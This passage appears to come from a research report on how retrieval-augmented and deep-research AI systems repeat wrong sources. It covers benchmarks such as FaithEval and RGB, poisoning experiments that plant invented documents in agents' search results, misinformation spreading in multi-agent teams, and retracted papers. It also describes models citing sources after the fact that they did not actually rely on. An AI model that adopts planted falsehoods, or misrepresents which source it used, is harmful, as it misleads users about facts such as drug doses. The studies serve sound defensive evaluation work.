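| 4 | 6 | 4 | The misprint led to a different error, which is a double failure. |

Correcting the leaflet won't help with the answer "8" in the third row, even though its labels mark it as a propagated source error. It does help in the last row, where the answer contradicts the leaflet. A developer relying on the labels alone would have chosen the wrong repair in both cases.

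The corrected copy is the best comparison because it has the same length, style and position in the prompt as the original. Removing the document changes all three, which matters because Yigit-Sert found that even correct passages can make a model miss some questions it would otherwise answer correctly.

Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so one run with each version of the leaflet isn't enough. If the model answers "8" in 14 of 20 runs with the misprint and in 2 of 20 with the corrected leaflet, the misprint raises the error rate by about 60 percentage points. If several retrieved documents repeat the misprint, the developer has to correct them all, or the remaining copies could hide its effect.

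The test requires control over what the model receives, so outsiders can't easily run it on a product like AI Overviews. A developer can run it, and can save effort by testing only the claims that the truth judge has flagged.

### Agreeing with a source or relying on it

The same problem affects citations. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish a citation that supports a statement from one that the model used to produce it. They call a citation "faithful" only if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it, which is a stricter meaning than the usual one.

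In their example, someone asks for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document names Berlin as the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that already knows the answer might write "Berlin" and cite the first document because it agrees. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the document. The model might also cite the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there, and in that case the citation is wrong as well.

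Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization and found it in up to 57% of citations in their experiment. Some systems do it by design, writing the answer first and then searching for supporting documents.

This affects how to read the "supported and false" cell. A model can learn a popular myth in training, repeat it, and cite a web page that contains it. If that page were removed, the model might just cite another one. The page is still harmful, because readers who follow the link will find what looks like confirmation.

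Removing a document can also make reliance look lower than it is. If a model knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany and reads it in the document, it will answer "Berlin" with or without the document. Changing "Berlin" to "Bonn" in the document is a stronger test. If the model then answers "Bonn", it can rely on the document over its own knowledge. That still doesn't prove it relied on the document when the two agreed, because a conflict may change how the model behaves.

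### Where the independent evidence comes from

The truth judge's evidence has to be independent of the retrieved documents. If a pharmacy's website copied its dose from the misprinted leaflet, checking the model's "8" against that website will make the wrong dose look correct. A truth judge with web search can easily make this mistake, since it may find the same page that gave the original system its wrong answer. For a drug dose, the regulator's current record would be better evidence than ten websites that all copied one leaflet.

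Good evidence doesn't always settle whether an answer is right, and a judge can't be much more reliable than the people whose labels define the right answer. Physicians wrote and graded the criteria for the health questions that Agnoli and colleagues used. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the physicians agreed with one another at only 0.68, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them slightly better, at 0.71.

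Many researchers remove disputed cases from their data. Alansari and Luqman dropped questions on which reliable sources conflict, as well as the whole subject of law, because the right answer there depends on the country. Fadeeva and colleagues removed claims that they couldn't verify. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably also removes many of the questions on which a RAG system is most likely to find a bad source.

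The removed claims can be as numerous as the errors. Fadeeva and colleagues labelled 5.0% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's claims false and 5.6% unverifiable, so the error rate would be 10.6% if every unverifiable claim were false. Reporting "unverifiable" or "experts disagree" in an extra column would let readers see that range. Another option is to replace a claim that may be open to dispute, such as "the maximum is 4 tablets", with a narrower one that is easy to check, such as "the national guideline gives a maximum of 4 tablets".

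Facts also change. Fadeeva and colleagues retrieved passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia but judged truth with a current web search. A claim could therefore be faithful to its passage, true in 2018 and false by the time they labelled it. Labelling it false is right if the user was asking about the present, but not if the question was about 2018.

The evaluator should record the date that each question refers to, along with the evidence and when someone checked it. One HalluScore question asks for the rate of value-added tax in Qatar "in 2025", so its answer shouldn't change if the rate changes in a later year. Without the year, someone would have to check the reference answer again before every new test.

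## Should a model repeat a source that it has reason to doubt?

A label such as "supported and false" identifies an error, but it doesn't settle whether the model should have corrected the source, repeated it with a warning or declined to answer. Two well-known benchmarks reward opposite choices.

### Benchmarks with opposite rules

In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) tested whether models stick to a passage that contradicts common knowledge. They took about 1,000 multiple-choice questions from school science and had a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer to each. One question is why a tree branch floats on water. The passage describes iron-like compounds in wood and shipbuilders who used magnetized wood, so the expected answer is "Wood is magnetic". The researchers told the models they tested to answer using only the passage.

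GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage, but gave the expected false answer only 47.5% of the time when it had the invented passages. Ming and colleagues count its other answers as failures. People gave the expected answer 95% of the time on a sample, so the passages weren't too hard to follow.

The 2024 benchmark RGB, from *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, expects a model to correct a wrong source instead of repeating it. Chen, Lin and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 questions that it could already answer, half in English and half in Chinese. They checked the answers, retrieved documents for each question and changed the answers in the documents by hand. The prompt warned the model about possible errors. If the model found any, it was supposed to say that the documents contained factual errors and then give the right answer.

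ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) answered 89% of the English questions correctly without documents, but only 9% when given falsified documents. It flagged an error in only 7 or 8 of its 100 English answers, depending on how they are counted. The paper also reports a "correction rate" of 57.14%, but this apparently means that ChatGPT corrected 4 of the 7 errors it flagged.

If we apply both sets of rules to the question about the branch, the results are:

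| Answer | FaithEval | RGB |
|---|---|---|
| "Wood is magnetic." | Correct | Wrong |
| "Wood is buoyant." | Wrong | Correct, but doesn't flag the error |
| "There are factual errors in the provided documents. Wood is buoyant." | Wrong | Correct, and flags the error |

The benchmarks don't strictly contradict each other, because their prompts differ. A model that followed each benchmark's prompt perfectly would get full marks on both. GPT-4o's 47.5% shows that it often failed to follow its instructions, even if many of the answers it gave instead were true.

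A FaithEval or RGB score can mislead when it is treated as a general measure of reliability. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests, includes FaithEval and gives models credit for following the false passage. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) uses RGB to measure robustness. Training a model to follow every document would probably improve its FaithEval score and worsen its RGB score.

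FaithEval does reward doubt in another task, where two documents disagree, for example about the name of the tiger in *Life of Pi*, and the expected answer is "conflict". But it gives no credit for pointing out that a document conflicts with something nearly everyone knows.

### The case for following the document

Chen and colleagues concede that RAG isn't designed to correct false documents. It assumes that the model lacks some knowledge and that the documents supply it.

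That assumption is often right, even outside a company's own rules. Someone who asks about a character in an unpublished novel wants an answer from the manuscript. If a country changed its prime minister after the model's training ended, a model that relies on its training instead of an up-to-date document will give a false answer. A model may be unable to distinguish a new fact from a mistake, because both contradict what it learned.

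Companies that build products on a model also need it to behave predictably. If a bank changes a fee in its documents, every customer should be told the new fee. Consistent behaviour also makes errors easier to repair, because correcting the misprinted leaflet (8 tablets a day instead of 4) would correct every answer based on it. But until someone notices the misprint, every patient who asks is told to take twice the safe dose.

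### The case for resisting it

Most people who ask about a drug dose want to know how much they can safely take, not what a leaflet contains. Many won't open the retrieved document, and they might not recognise the error if they did. Citing an official leaflet makes the problem worse, because the wrong dose then looks as if someone has checked it.

How far a model should resist a source depends on how good its reason for doubt is. A conflicting answer from training is a fairly weak reason on its own, since models can be much too confident in their prior answers. Some better reasons don't rely on memory. For example, the leaflet might have 8 in one paragraph and 4 in its dosage table, or a newer edition might differ from it. The model can show the user this kind of evidence to check.

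### Three tasks

Suppose a model is summarising a report that gives a city's population as 5 million when it is really 3 million. If the summary changed the figure to 3 million without saying so, it would misrepresent the report and hide the mistake from a reader who is deciding whether to trust the report. The summary should keep the 5 million, and the model can point out the error in a separate note.

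**Answering a medical question.** If the model has good reason to doubt the dose in the leaflet, it shouldn't simply repeat it, because a misprinted dose could harm the patient. But if it answers "4" without mentioning the discrepancy, the patient may later see the 8 in the leaflet and decide that the chatbot made a mistake. The model could also be wrong, perhaps because the leaflet is for a new low-strength tablet, and a bare "4" gives the patient no reason to check.

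When a model searches company files, some of the documents it finds make their own statements true. If a shop's policy gives customers 30 days to return an item, then customers have 30 days, and the model should only question whether the policy is current and whether it contains a typing error. But a memo in the same folder that puts a competitor's market share at 40% describes the outside world, so it can be wrong in the same way as any web page.

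### Naming the source and stating the doubt

In all three tasks, the model can attribute the claim, explain its doubt and give the alternative. For the leaflet, the answer could be:

> Don't take more than 4 tablets a day unless a pharmacist confirms that it's safe. The leaflet gives a maximum of 8, but that looks like a misprint, because the usual maximum is 4.

Repeating the document's figure with a warning does less damage than silently correcting it when the model's doubt is mistaken, because the figure is still in the answer. In the earlier example with 1,000 documents, the sceptical model replaced about 29 correct answers with false ones. If it had added warnings instead, users would still have seen the correct answers, but only 12 of its 41 warnings would have been justified. People may learn to ignore warnings that are wrong 70% of the time.

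There is some evidence that asking models to look for problems makes their answers less accurate. Ming and colleagues took their instruction to answer "conflict" when documents disagree and added it to questions whose documents had no conflict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, and GPT-4o's fell from 85% to 83%. But the instruction made the model replace its whole answer with one word, so any false alarm meant losing the answer. Stating a doubt alongside the answer should do less harm.

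An alternative answer is probably the riskiest part to include, because a model can be right to reject a document and still be wrong itself, as GPT-4o was about the congressman's appointment in ClashEval. If a model has good reason to doubt the document but no good evidence for another answer, it should state only the doubt.

### How attribution changes the score

"The leaflet gives a maximum of 8" is true even though "the maximum is 8" is false, because the first claim is about the leaflet, not the drug. This causes problems for programs that split answers into claims and score each one, because they may either keep the reference to the leaflet or drop it and check only whether the maximum is 8. The table shows the share of claims that would count as faithful and as true in each case.

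| Answer | Faithful | True, attribution kept | True, attribution dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The maximum is 8." | 1/1 | 0/1 | 0/1 |
| "According to the leaflet, the maximum is 8." | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0/1 |
| "The leaflet gives a maximum of 8. That is a misprint. The correct maximum is 4." | 1/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 |

The most useful answer gets the lowest faithfulness score, because the leaflet doesn't support the claims about the misprint and the correct dose. If the program drops the attribution, it also marks that answer down for a false claim that the answer rejects.

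Keeping the attribution when scoring truth would let a model get a perfect truth score by adding "according to the document" to everything. "According to the leaflet, the maximum is 8" would be scored as both faithful and true, but a patient who reads it may still take 8 tablets.

String matching can also produce odd results. Ming and colleagues count a response as correct if it mentions the expected answer, so "The passage claims that wood is magnetic, but wood is buoyant" passes FaithEval, and it should do well on RGB too. "It is nonsense that wood is magnetic" would also pass FaithEval, although it rejects the expected answer.

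An evaluator could fix some of this by also recording whether the answer endorses, reports or disputes each claim. A more direct test would be to show people the answer and ask how many tablets they would take.

Whether it is honest to attribute a claim to a source without further comment depends partly on the question. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements. But it allows Claude to explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the question makes the framework clear. By that standard, "According to the leaflet, 8" is an honest answer to "What maximum does the leaflet give?" but a misleading answer to "How many can I take?" if the model has good reason to think that 8 is wrong.

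### Caveats that readers may never reach

A warning helps only if people read it. Meta AI's caution about the false *Le Point* story didn't appear until the sixth paragraph. The researcher Morgan Wack told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing, but doubted that they excuse an answer that has already repeated the falsehood several times. This is one expert's opinion about one answer, not a measurement of how many readers stop before the sixth paragraph. Still, it's a good reason to put the doubt before the doubtful claim, or at least in the same sentence.

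Adding more warnings only partly solves the problem, because developers are also trying to remove unnecessary ones. Askell and Carlsmith list excessive caveats among the habits that make Claude annoying and less useful. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe fewer unnecessary caveats as an improvement in the March 2026 model GPT-5.3 Instant. Needless caveats do waste readers' time, but a model trained to write fewer caveats might also drop the one about the misprint, so developers need to test for that.

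### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. The October 2025 version recommends expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions (OpenAI, 2025). The version OpenAI cited to NPR in 2026 tells the assistant to focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources". According to the release notes, an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

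OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness is a default that users and developers can override only with explicit instructions. FaithEval's prompt explicitly specifies which material the model should use, but it contains no explicit instruction to present falsehoods as facts. The answer "According to the passage, wood is magnetic" would arguably satisfy both the prompt and the default.

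Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) addresses retrieved documents more directly. It classes documents and search results as "conversational inputs" and asks Claude to judge how reliable they are. Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of low-quality websites. This is close to the betting rule of following whichever is more reliable. The constitution gives less guidance on a normally reliable document with one mistake, such as the leaflet. Anthropic says it may write more specific guidelines on weighing search results.

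The constitution also limits what operators, the companies that build products on Claude, can require. An operator can restrict Claude to certain tasks without giving a reason, so an instruction to answer only from the company's files would normally be acceptable. But operators can't have Claude give users false information that could deceive them or endanger their health. Claude should also be willing to tell users what it can't help with. If the files contain the misprinted leaflet and Claude has good reason to doubt the dose, it could follow the restriction and still tell the patient to check with a pharmacist.

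Trusting a document's facts is different from obeying its instructions. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside a document as information, not as commands. According to OpenAI's release notes, its models may sometimes give a tool's output "implicit authority" when this fits what the user wants. Neither rule requires a model to treat everything it retrieves as true.

These documents describe what the companies want, and their models don't always comply. When OpenAI tested its later GPT-5 models against the text-related parts of the Model Spec, their overall compliance scores were in the mid-to-high 80s. Those scores cover many kinds of behaviour, so they don't show how often a model handles a doubtful source correctly. A rule about preferring reliable sources might not have stopped GPT-5.5 from following outdated medical advice, because that advice had once been official guidance.

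## What happens to a false source in long research tasks and teams of agents?

A warning about a doubtful source helps only if it reaches the final answer. In a long research task, a model may rewrite the same claim several times before anyone reads it, and each rewrite can drop the warning or the name of the source.

A research agent such as Gemini Deep Research works in a loop, which *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divides into planning, searching and summarising. In each round, the agent decides what to look up, searches, and writes notes on the results, which it uses to plan the next search. After many rounds, it writes a report. By then it may be working mainly from its notes instead of the original pages.

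### Faithful to the notes, unfaithful to the source

Suppose the painkiller's leaflet is correct, and also mentions a hospital trial with a higher dose.

| Stage | Text | Faithful to the stage before? | Faithful to the leaflet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet | "The maximum is 4 tablets a day. In a hospital trial, patients took 8 a day under supervision." | | |
| First note | "Patients took 8 tablets a day in a trial." | Yes | Yes |
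| Second note | "Up to 8 tablets a day is safe." | No | No |
| Report | "You can safely take up to 8 tablets a day." | Yes | No |

The first note is accurate but leaves out the maximum and the supervision. The second note turns what happened in a trial into safety advice, and the report repeats that advice accurately.

A judge that compares the report with the notes will label the claim faithful, so the mistake counts as a propagated source error. If the judge has the leaflet, it will label the claim unfaithful, and the mistake counts as a double failure. To find the mistake, a developer has to keep the original pages and check the report against them.

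Zhan and colleagues made this kind of comparison for six research agents, including those from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. They reconstructed each agent's steps from what its web page displayed, then compared the claims in its notes and report with the documents it had retrieved. Between 22% and 32% of claims either had no support in any retrieved document or cited a document that didn't support them. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because two other agents had done badly on 75 of the 100 tasks, and the other 25 had no answer. The researchers didn't check whether the unsupported claims were false.

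In the five systems whose plans were visible, Zhan and colleagues found that only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps were based on an earlier hallucination. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to other errors came in the first third of the work.

### One misleading document

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the original page is false. For each of 100 research tasks, they had a model invent a specific false conclusion and documents supporting it. One task asked how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The planted documents recommended a made-up keyword, presented as new in the chemistry program Gaussian 23 and adopted by 92% of research groups.

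The 5,933 documents left after filtering were written as papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts, and they named invented institutions with high, medium or low authority. People checked all 100 conclusions against authoritative records and confirmed that they were false.

Zhu and colleagues put the documents into the search results of two open research frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running three different models. Their main measure is the false-conclusion adoption rate:

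adoption rate = reports that endorse the false conclusion / all valid completed reports

A report that mentions the conclusion only to quote or reject it doesn't count. The model that judged the reports agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

| Misleading documents available | Average adoption rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 59.5% |
| 3 | 61.0% |
| 4 | 60.3% |
| 5 | 58.3% |

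The 0% shows that the agents adopted the conclusions because of the planted documents. It doesn't show that the agents were otherwise accurate, since even an inaccurate agent would hardly invent the same keyword and the same 92% by accident. The test is also hard in one respect, because a model has no prior answer to set against a conclusion about something that doesn't exist, whereas it would have one for a well-known drug dose.

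The documents' position in the search results hardly mattered. The average adoption rate was 66.2% with the documents at the top of the list, 65.5% with them spread through it and 64.5% with them at the bottom. Timing mattered much more. The rate was 40.5% when the documents appeared in the first search, 44.2% when they appeared during later searches and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report.

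An agent that keeps researching after it reads a false claim apparently has a chance to replace or forget it. WebThinker, which breaks a task into smaller questions and compresses what it reads, adopted 27.7% of the false conclusions it found in the first search, compared with 53.3% for DeerFlow. That advantage disappeared when the documents containing the false conclusions came last (87.7% for WebThinker and 83.3% for DeerFlow), so WebThinker probably wasn't any better at recognising false conclusions.

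Zhu and colleagues also split the adoption rate into two factors:

adoption rate = share of tasks in which the agent retrieved a misleading document × share of those in which it adopted the conclusion

For Intern-S1-Pro, this gives 0.72 × 0.764 = 55% in WebThinker and 0.94 × 0.809 = 76% in DeerFlow. Most of that difference comes from how often the agent found a misleading document. With Qwen3.5, both frameworks found one almost every time, and the difference came from how they handled it.

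### Authority and style

The agents were more likely to adopt a conclusion from a prestigious institution or from something that looked like a research paper. The table compares the average for the open frameworks with Gemini Deep Research.

| Source | Open frameworks | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High authority, paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium authority, paper | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low authority, paper | 46.2% | 8% |
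| High authority, blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| High authority, news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| High authority, social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

Gemini's drop to 8% for low-authority sources is the most encouraging result in the study. But its other rates are hard to compare with those of the open frameworks, because Zhu and colleagues couldn't alter Google's search results and gave Gemini the documents as local sources instead. People who give an agent a file usually want it to use the file, so Gemini might be more sceptical of the same text on a web page.

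### Recognising a bad document and using it anyway

Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues had five models with web search check every document, and kept only those that all five labelled misleading. Three of the five models later ran the agents. So a model could identify a document as misleading when asked about it directly, and still adopt its conclusion while writing a report.

This is a real gap, but the perfect recognition rate comes partly from the filter. Zhu and colleagues rewrote or discarded any document that a checker accepted as real, so even a checker that called every document misleading would have had a perfect rate.

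The tasks also differed, because a checker answers one question about one document, while an agent has to write a whole report and isn't asked to check whether each document is genuine. Zhu and colleagues therefore tried two defences in DeerFlow. The first was a prompt that told the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or independent sources supported it. The second was another agent, running the same model, which searched for evidence on each important claim in the finished report and then kept, corrected, qualified or removed the claim.

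| Defence | Adoption rate, lowest to highest of three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60% to 76% |
| Verification prompt | 37% to 57% |
| Claim-by-claim review | 20% to 58% |
| Both | 15% to 62% |

Both defences helped every model, but neither was reliable. The reviewer searched the same collection as the first agent, so it could find the planted documents again and treat them as confirmation. With Intern-S1-Pro, using both defences gave a rate of 62%, slightly worse than either alone (57% and 58%), though a difference that small could be chance.

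### Stopping too early

An agent can also go wrong when it has everything it needs to find the truth. *DRNOISE* (2026) is a set of 100 research tasks in which no single document contains the answer, and the agent has to work it out from records. One task asks which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The certificates and delivery records show that it was Brindle Components. The researchers then added one short trade review that named a different supplier, and left all the records in place.

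GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0%. GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one of the true records every time, but it made fewer searches (an average of 4.5 instead of 7.1). It found a complete set of records for the answer in 16 tasks, down from 45.

GPT-5.4 could usually work out the right answer despite the false review when it didn't have to search. When the researchers gave it all the records and the review together, it got 91 of the 100 tasks right, compared with 12 in the matching run where it had to search.

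A simple model from the same study shows why stopping early does so much damage. Suppose an agent needs m more steps to disprove a false claim, and has a probability s of stopping before each one. If it accepts the claim whenever it stops early, then

P(false answer) = 1 − (1 − s)^m

With s = 0.2 and m = 5, that is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A larger search budget won't help, because the agent never uses it.

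A general instruction to verify the evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to only 28. Instructions that distinguished summaries from the underlying records raised it to 64 or 67, but the researchers wrote these instructions knowing what the false document would look like.

### When one agent in a team has a false fact

Some systems divide a task among several agents, partly in the hope that they will catch each other's mistakes. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested this with three copies of the same model, none of them instructed to deceive. The agents debated questions about facts, common sense and moral judgement after one, two or all three of them had received a passage pointing to a wrong answer.

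As a baseline, Becker and colleagues also ran three copies that received the same passages but never communicated, and took a majority vote.

A majority vote can hide an agent's error without anyone correcting it. Suppose each agent is right 80% of the time, or 30% if it has read a false passage, and that their errors are independent. If none of three agents has read the passage, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If one has, the majority is still right about 74% of the time, even though the agents never communicate and so can't correct each other.

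With one misinformed agent, the debates were never significantly better than the silent vote, and on moral questions they were 7 to 12 percentage points worse. The misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others, whereas in a vote they would have outnumbered it.

When two or three agents were misinformed, debate beat the silent vote by up to 24 points, or up to 29 when the last speaker's answer decided the outcome, although Llama-3.3 benefited less consistently than the other two models. These groups recovered only part of their lost accuracy. When all three agents had the false passage, they were still 16 to 45 points less accurate than one agent without it.

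The misinformed agent spread its error mainly by disagreeing more often, and sometimes by speaking last. Other agents adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, compared with 0% to 17% when it spoke first. An agent that disagreed with it was no more likely to adopt its answer than any other dissenter's.

When all the agents had the false passage and decided by voting, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points. The warning did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true. Becker and colleagues also added a verifier that listed unsupported claims before the vote, but it never improved accuracy, perhaps because the agents had already given their answers.

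The debates used only passages that two other models had confirmed were misleading. On the moral and common-sense questions, these passages did three to seven times as much damage to a single agent as the other passages did, so a typical false passage would probably do less harm than the ones in the debates.

### When agents pass work along

In many teams, each agent does one part of a job and hands the result to the next. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the first agent an outdated notice about a change of data source and tracked the notice through six popular frameworks. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams that had a reviewer.

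The result is much worse than in the debates, probably because the agents had less to check the notice against. Becker's agents all answered the same question and could use what they already knew. An agent that receives finished work has no obvious way to tell that the work's data source is out of date. Xie and colleagues also put the notice in the first agent's instructions, which an agent has more reason to trust than a retrieved page.

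In teams with a supervisor, an error reached far more agents when it started with the supervisor than when it started with a worker. In the framework LangGraph, an error given to the supervisor reached every agent, while the same error given to a worker reached only 9.7%. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%.

Xie and colleagues argue that errors do more harm when they are corrected late. They report that the number of contaminated rounds rose from 1.0 to 3.9 when they delayed a correction from the second step to the sixth. That number has to rise with almost any delay, because it includes the bad work done before the correction. It shows how much work a team may have to redo, but not whether the agents resist being corrected.

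### When AI errors become sources

An error can also spread between unconnected systems. Suppose a model makes a false claim that isn't in its documents, which is a double failure. If someone publishes the answer and a search engine indexes the page, another model can retrieve it and repeat the claim accurately, which is a propagated source error.

How far a false source spreads depends on r, the average number of new false pages that each false page produces. If r is below 1, a single error leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) false pages in total, including the first, which is 2 pages when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the average number of new false pages doesn't shrink from one round to the next. None of the studies below measured r, but they cover parts of this loop.

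A hoax by Swedish researchers is the closest thing to a real example. *AI naletela na vymyslenú chorobu a rozdávala zdravotné rady* (2026), from the Slovak broadcaster ta3, reports that they created an online trail for a disease that doesn't exist, with symptoms, scientific texts and a history. The trail included absurd clues, such as a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise. *Should you trust an AI doctor?* (2026), from the American Council on Science and Health, reports that chatbots repeated the claims anyway and that the disease even appeared in the scientific literature. Because the researchers planted this error, the case doesn't show how often a model's own mistakes spread in the same way.

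There is good evidence that AI systems retrieve a lot of AI-written text. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) collected the pages that ChatGPT cited for about 1,000 questions, mostly requests for comparisons, such as between products or restaurants. A detector classified 38.9% of the pages as at least partly AI-generated in January 2026, and 42.7% in June. Detectors make mistakes, and Druck and Smith work for a marketing firm whose customers want to appear in AI answers. AI-written pages can also be accurate.

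The evidence on what happens next comes from simulations. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) started with ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and gradually added 20 AI-written pages per question. When AI-written pages made up 67% of the collection, they made up about 80% of the top ten search results. The answers' accuracy barely changed, because the AI-written pages summarised the originals and were right more often than the originals (67% against 52%).

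Yu and colleagues repeated the test with AI-generated pages written to mislead. With a retriever that matches exact words, these pages made up as much as 24% of the top results, but the model almost never cited them, and accuracy fell by less than 3 points. The damage was far smaller than in most of the experiments on wrong documents, perhaps because good pages were always available too.

Druck and Smith simulated the full loop, in which a model answered a question from web pages, turned its answer into an article, and then answered again with that article among its sources. After many rounds, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations had ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time. The model cited articles based on its own answers about four times as often as it cited other AI-written pages.

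One name went from half of the answers about the best Twitch streamers to all of them, and another common name disappeared. A false claim could also disappear or become permanent. But Druck and Smith left out questions with one correct answer, and they didn't show that this kind of collapse is already happening on the real web.

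## How can a retrieval pipeline limit the harm from wrong sources?

A company that runs a RAG system can't stop others from publishing false pages, but it controls most of the steps between a page and an answer. It can clean up its documents before anyone asks a question, give doubtful ones less weight, change how the model combines them, and check the answer. These measures don't all reduce the same kind of failure.

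| Measure | Propagated source errors | Double failures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, date or withdraw documents | Fewer | Fewer if new documents fill gaps, more if withdrawals leave gaps |
| Give doubtful documents less weight | Fewer | More if a good document loses its weight by mistake |
| Answer from each document separately, then combine | Fewer if most documents are right | Fewer, because the other answers can outvote one misreading |
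| Check claims against the same documents | No change | Fewer |
| Check claims against independent evidence | Fewer | Fewer |

### Removing bad documents in advance

The misprinted leaflet (8 tablets instead of 4) does no harm if someone corrects it before a patient asks. Whoever corrects the original file must also update the index of chunks that the retriever searches and remove any other copies, because the system can keep answering "8" until then. Dating every document helps too, because a program can then drop an old edition when a new one arrives.

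Scientific papers are a good test of this kind of maintenance, because a journal that no longer stands behind a paper formally retracts it and publishes a notice. A retracted paper can still contain true claims, since journals also retract for reasons such as conflicts of interest, but readers should at least know about the retraction.

AI research tools often fail to filter out or flag retracted papers. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) tested four tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. In June 2025, Elicit cited 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and in August it cited only 5. This is good evidence that adding retraction data helps, although other parts of the product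 may have changed in those two months.

In a larger test between June and September 2025, reported in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. The first two questions asked for an overview of the topic and relevant articles, without naming the paper. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted paper without a warning in 2 of 15 cases, ChatGPT 5 in 3, and SciSpace, a tool for researchers, in 8. A low count may only mean that the tool didn't find the paper, not that it was cautious. The other questions named the paper and asked for a summary, whether the journal had retracted it, and why. ChatGPT 5 answered all five questions correctly for 8 papers, while none of the three tools made for research did so for any paper.

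The problem persists. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026), McIntosh and Agrawal reported that ChatGPT had recommended a 2015 immunology paper as the "one authoritative citation" on its subject, although the journal had retracted it in 2024 for falsified data. They give only two such examples, which don't show how often this happens.

Counting retracted citations can also reward a model that invents references. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked three models which study had reached each one, so naming the retracted paper was correct if the model also gave a warning. ChatGPT-4o used retracted papers in 74 answers and left out the warning in 27 or 28 of them. Grok 3 used them in 69 and left it out in 37. DeepSeek used only one, but it invented references in 82 answers.

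*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for AI research systems that has this weakness:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations used as support, or 1 if there are none)

A report with 20 supporting citations, 2 of them to retracted papers without a warning, scores 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. A report scores a perfect 1 if it cites nothing or if all its references are invented. The paper also notes that retractions are rare, so a system that searches broadly may score about 0.998 even if it does nothing about them. It therefore recommends using the score on subjects with a lot of fraud or dispute.

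### Why a list of bad documents isn't enough

No complete list of retractions exists. Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch, which maintains a retraction database by hand, told MIT Technology Review that a comprehensive one would need more resources than anyone has. Publishers also label retractions in different ways, and unmarked copies of a paper can remain on other websites after the journal has marked its own. In *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, MSK Library's medical librarians say tools should check several lists and show the date of their information.

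Withdrawing a paper also leaves behind other papers that repeat its claims. Thornhill (2026), in *Retracted, but still cited*, matched the Retraction Watch database with a citation index and found that about a third of dated citations to retracted papers came after the retraction. The median delay was 614 days. Some of those citations may be warnings, but a retriever can find the others and pass on the claim even if the retracted paper has been removed.

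Asking a language model to pick out retracted papers doesn't solve this. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which 21 chatbots looked for retracted papers in a list of 132 publications. The chatbots were unreliable and gave different results when the researchers repeated the same prompt.

Models can miss a retraction label even when it is printed on the paper. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, gave ChatGPT and Gemini a retracted paper with "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages and asked for a summary. Neither gave a warning. Tay recommends looking up each paper's identifier in the Retraction Watch database and leaving out retracted papers by default. If a user needs one, perhaps for a history of the subject,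 an ordinary program should add the label to the citation so that the label doesn't depend on the model.

### Giving doubtful documents less weight

Most wrong documents never get a retraction notice, so a developer may have only a credibility score for each document, from a fact-checking program or another model. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses these scores to change how much the model draws on each document as it writes.

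For each new word, an attention head spreads its attention over the earlier words, with weights that add up to 1. CrAM changes those weights in three steps:

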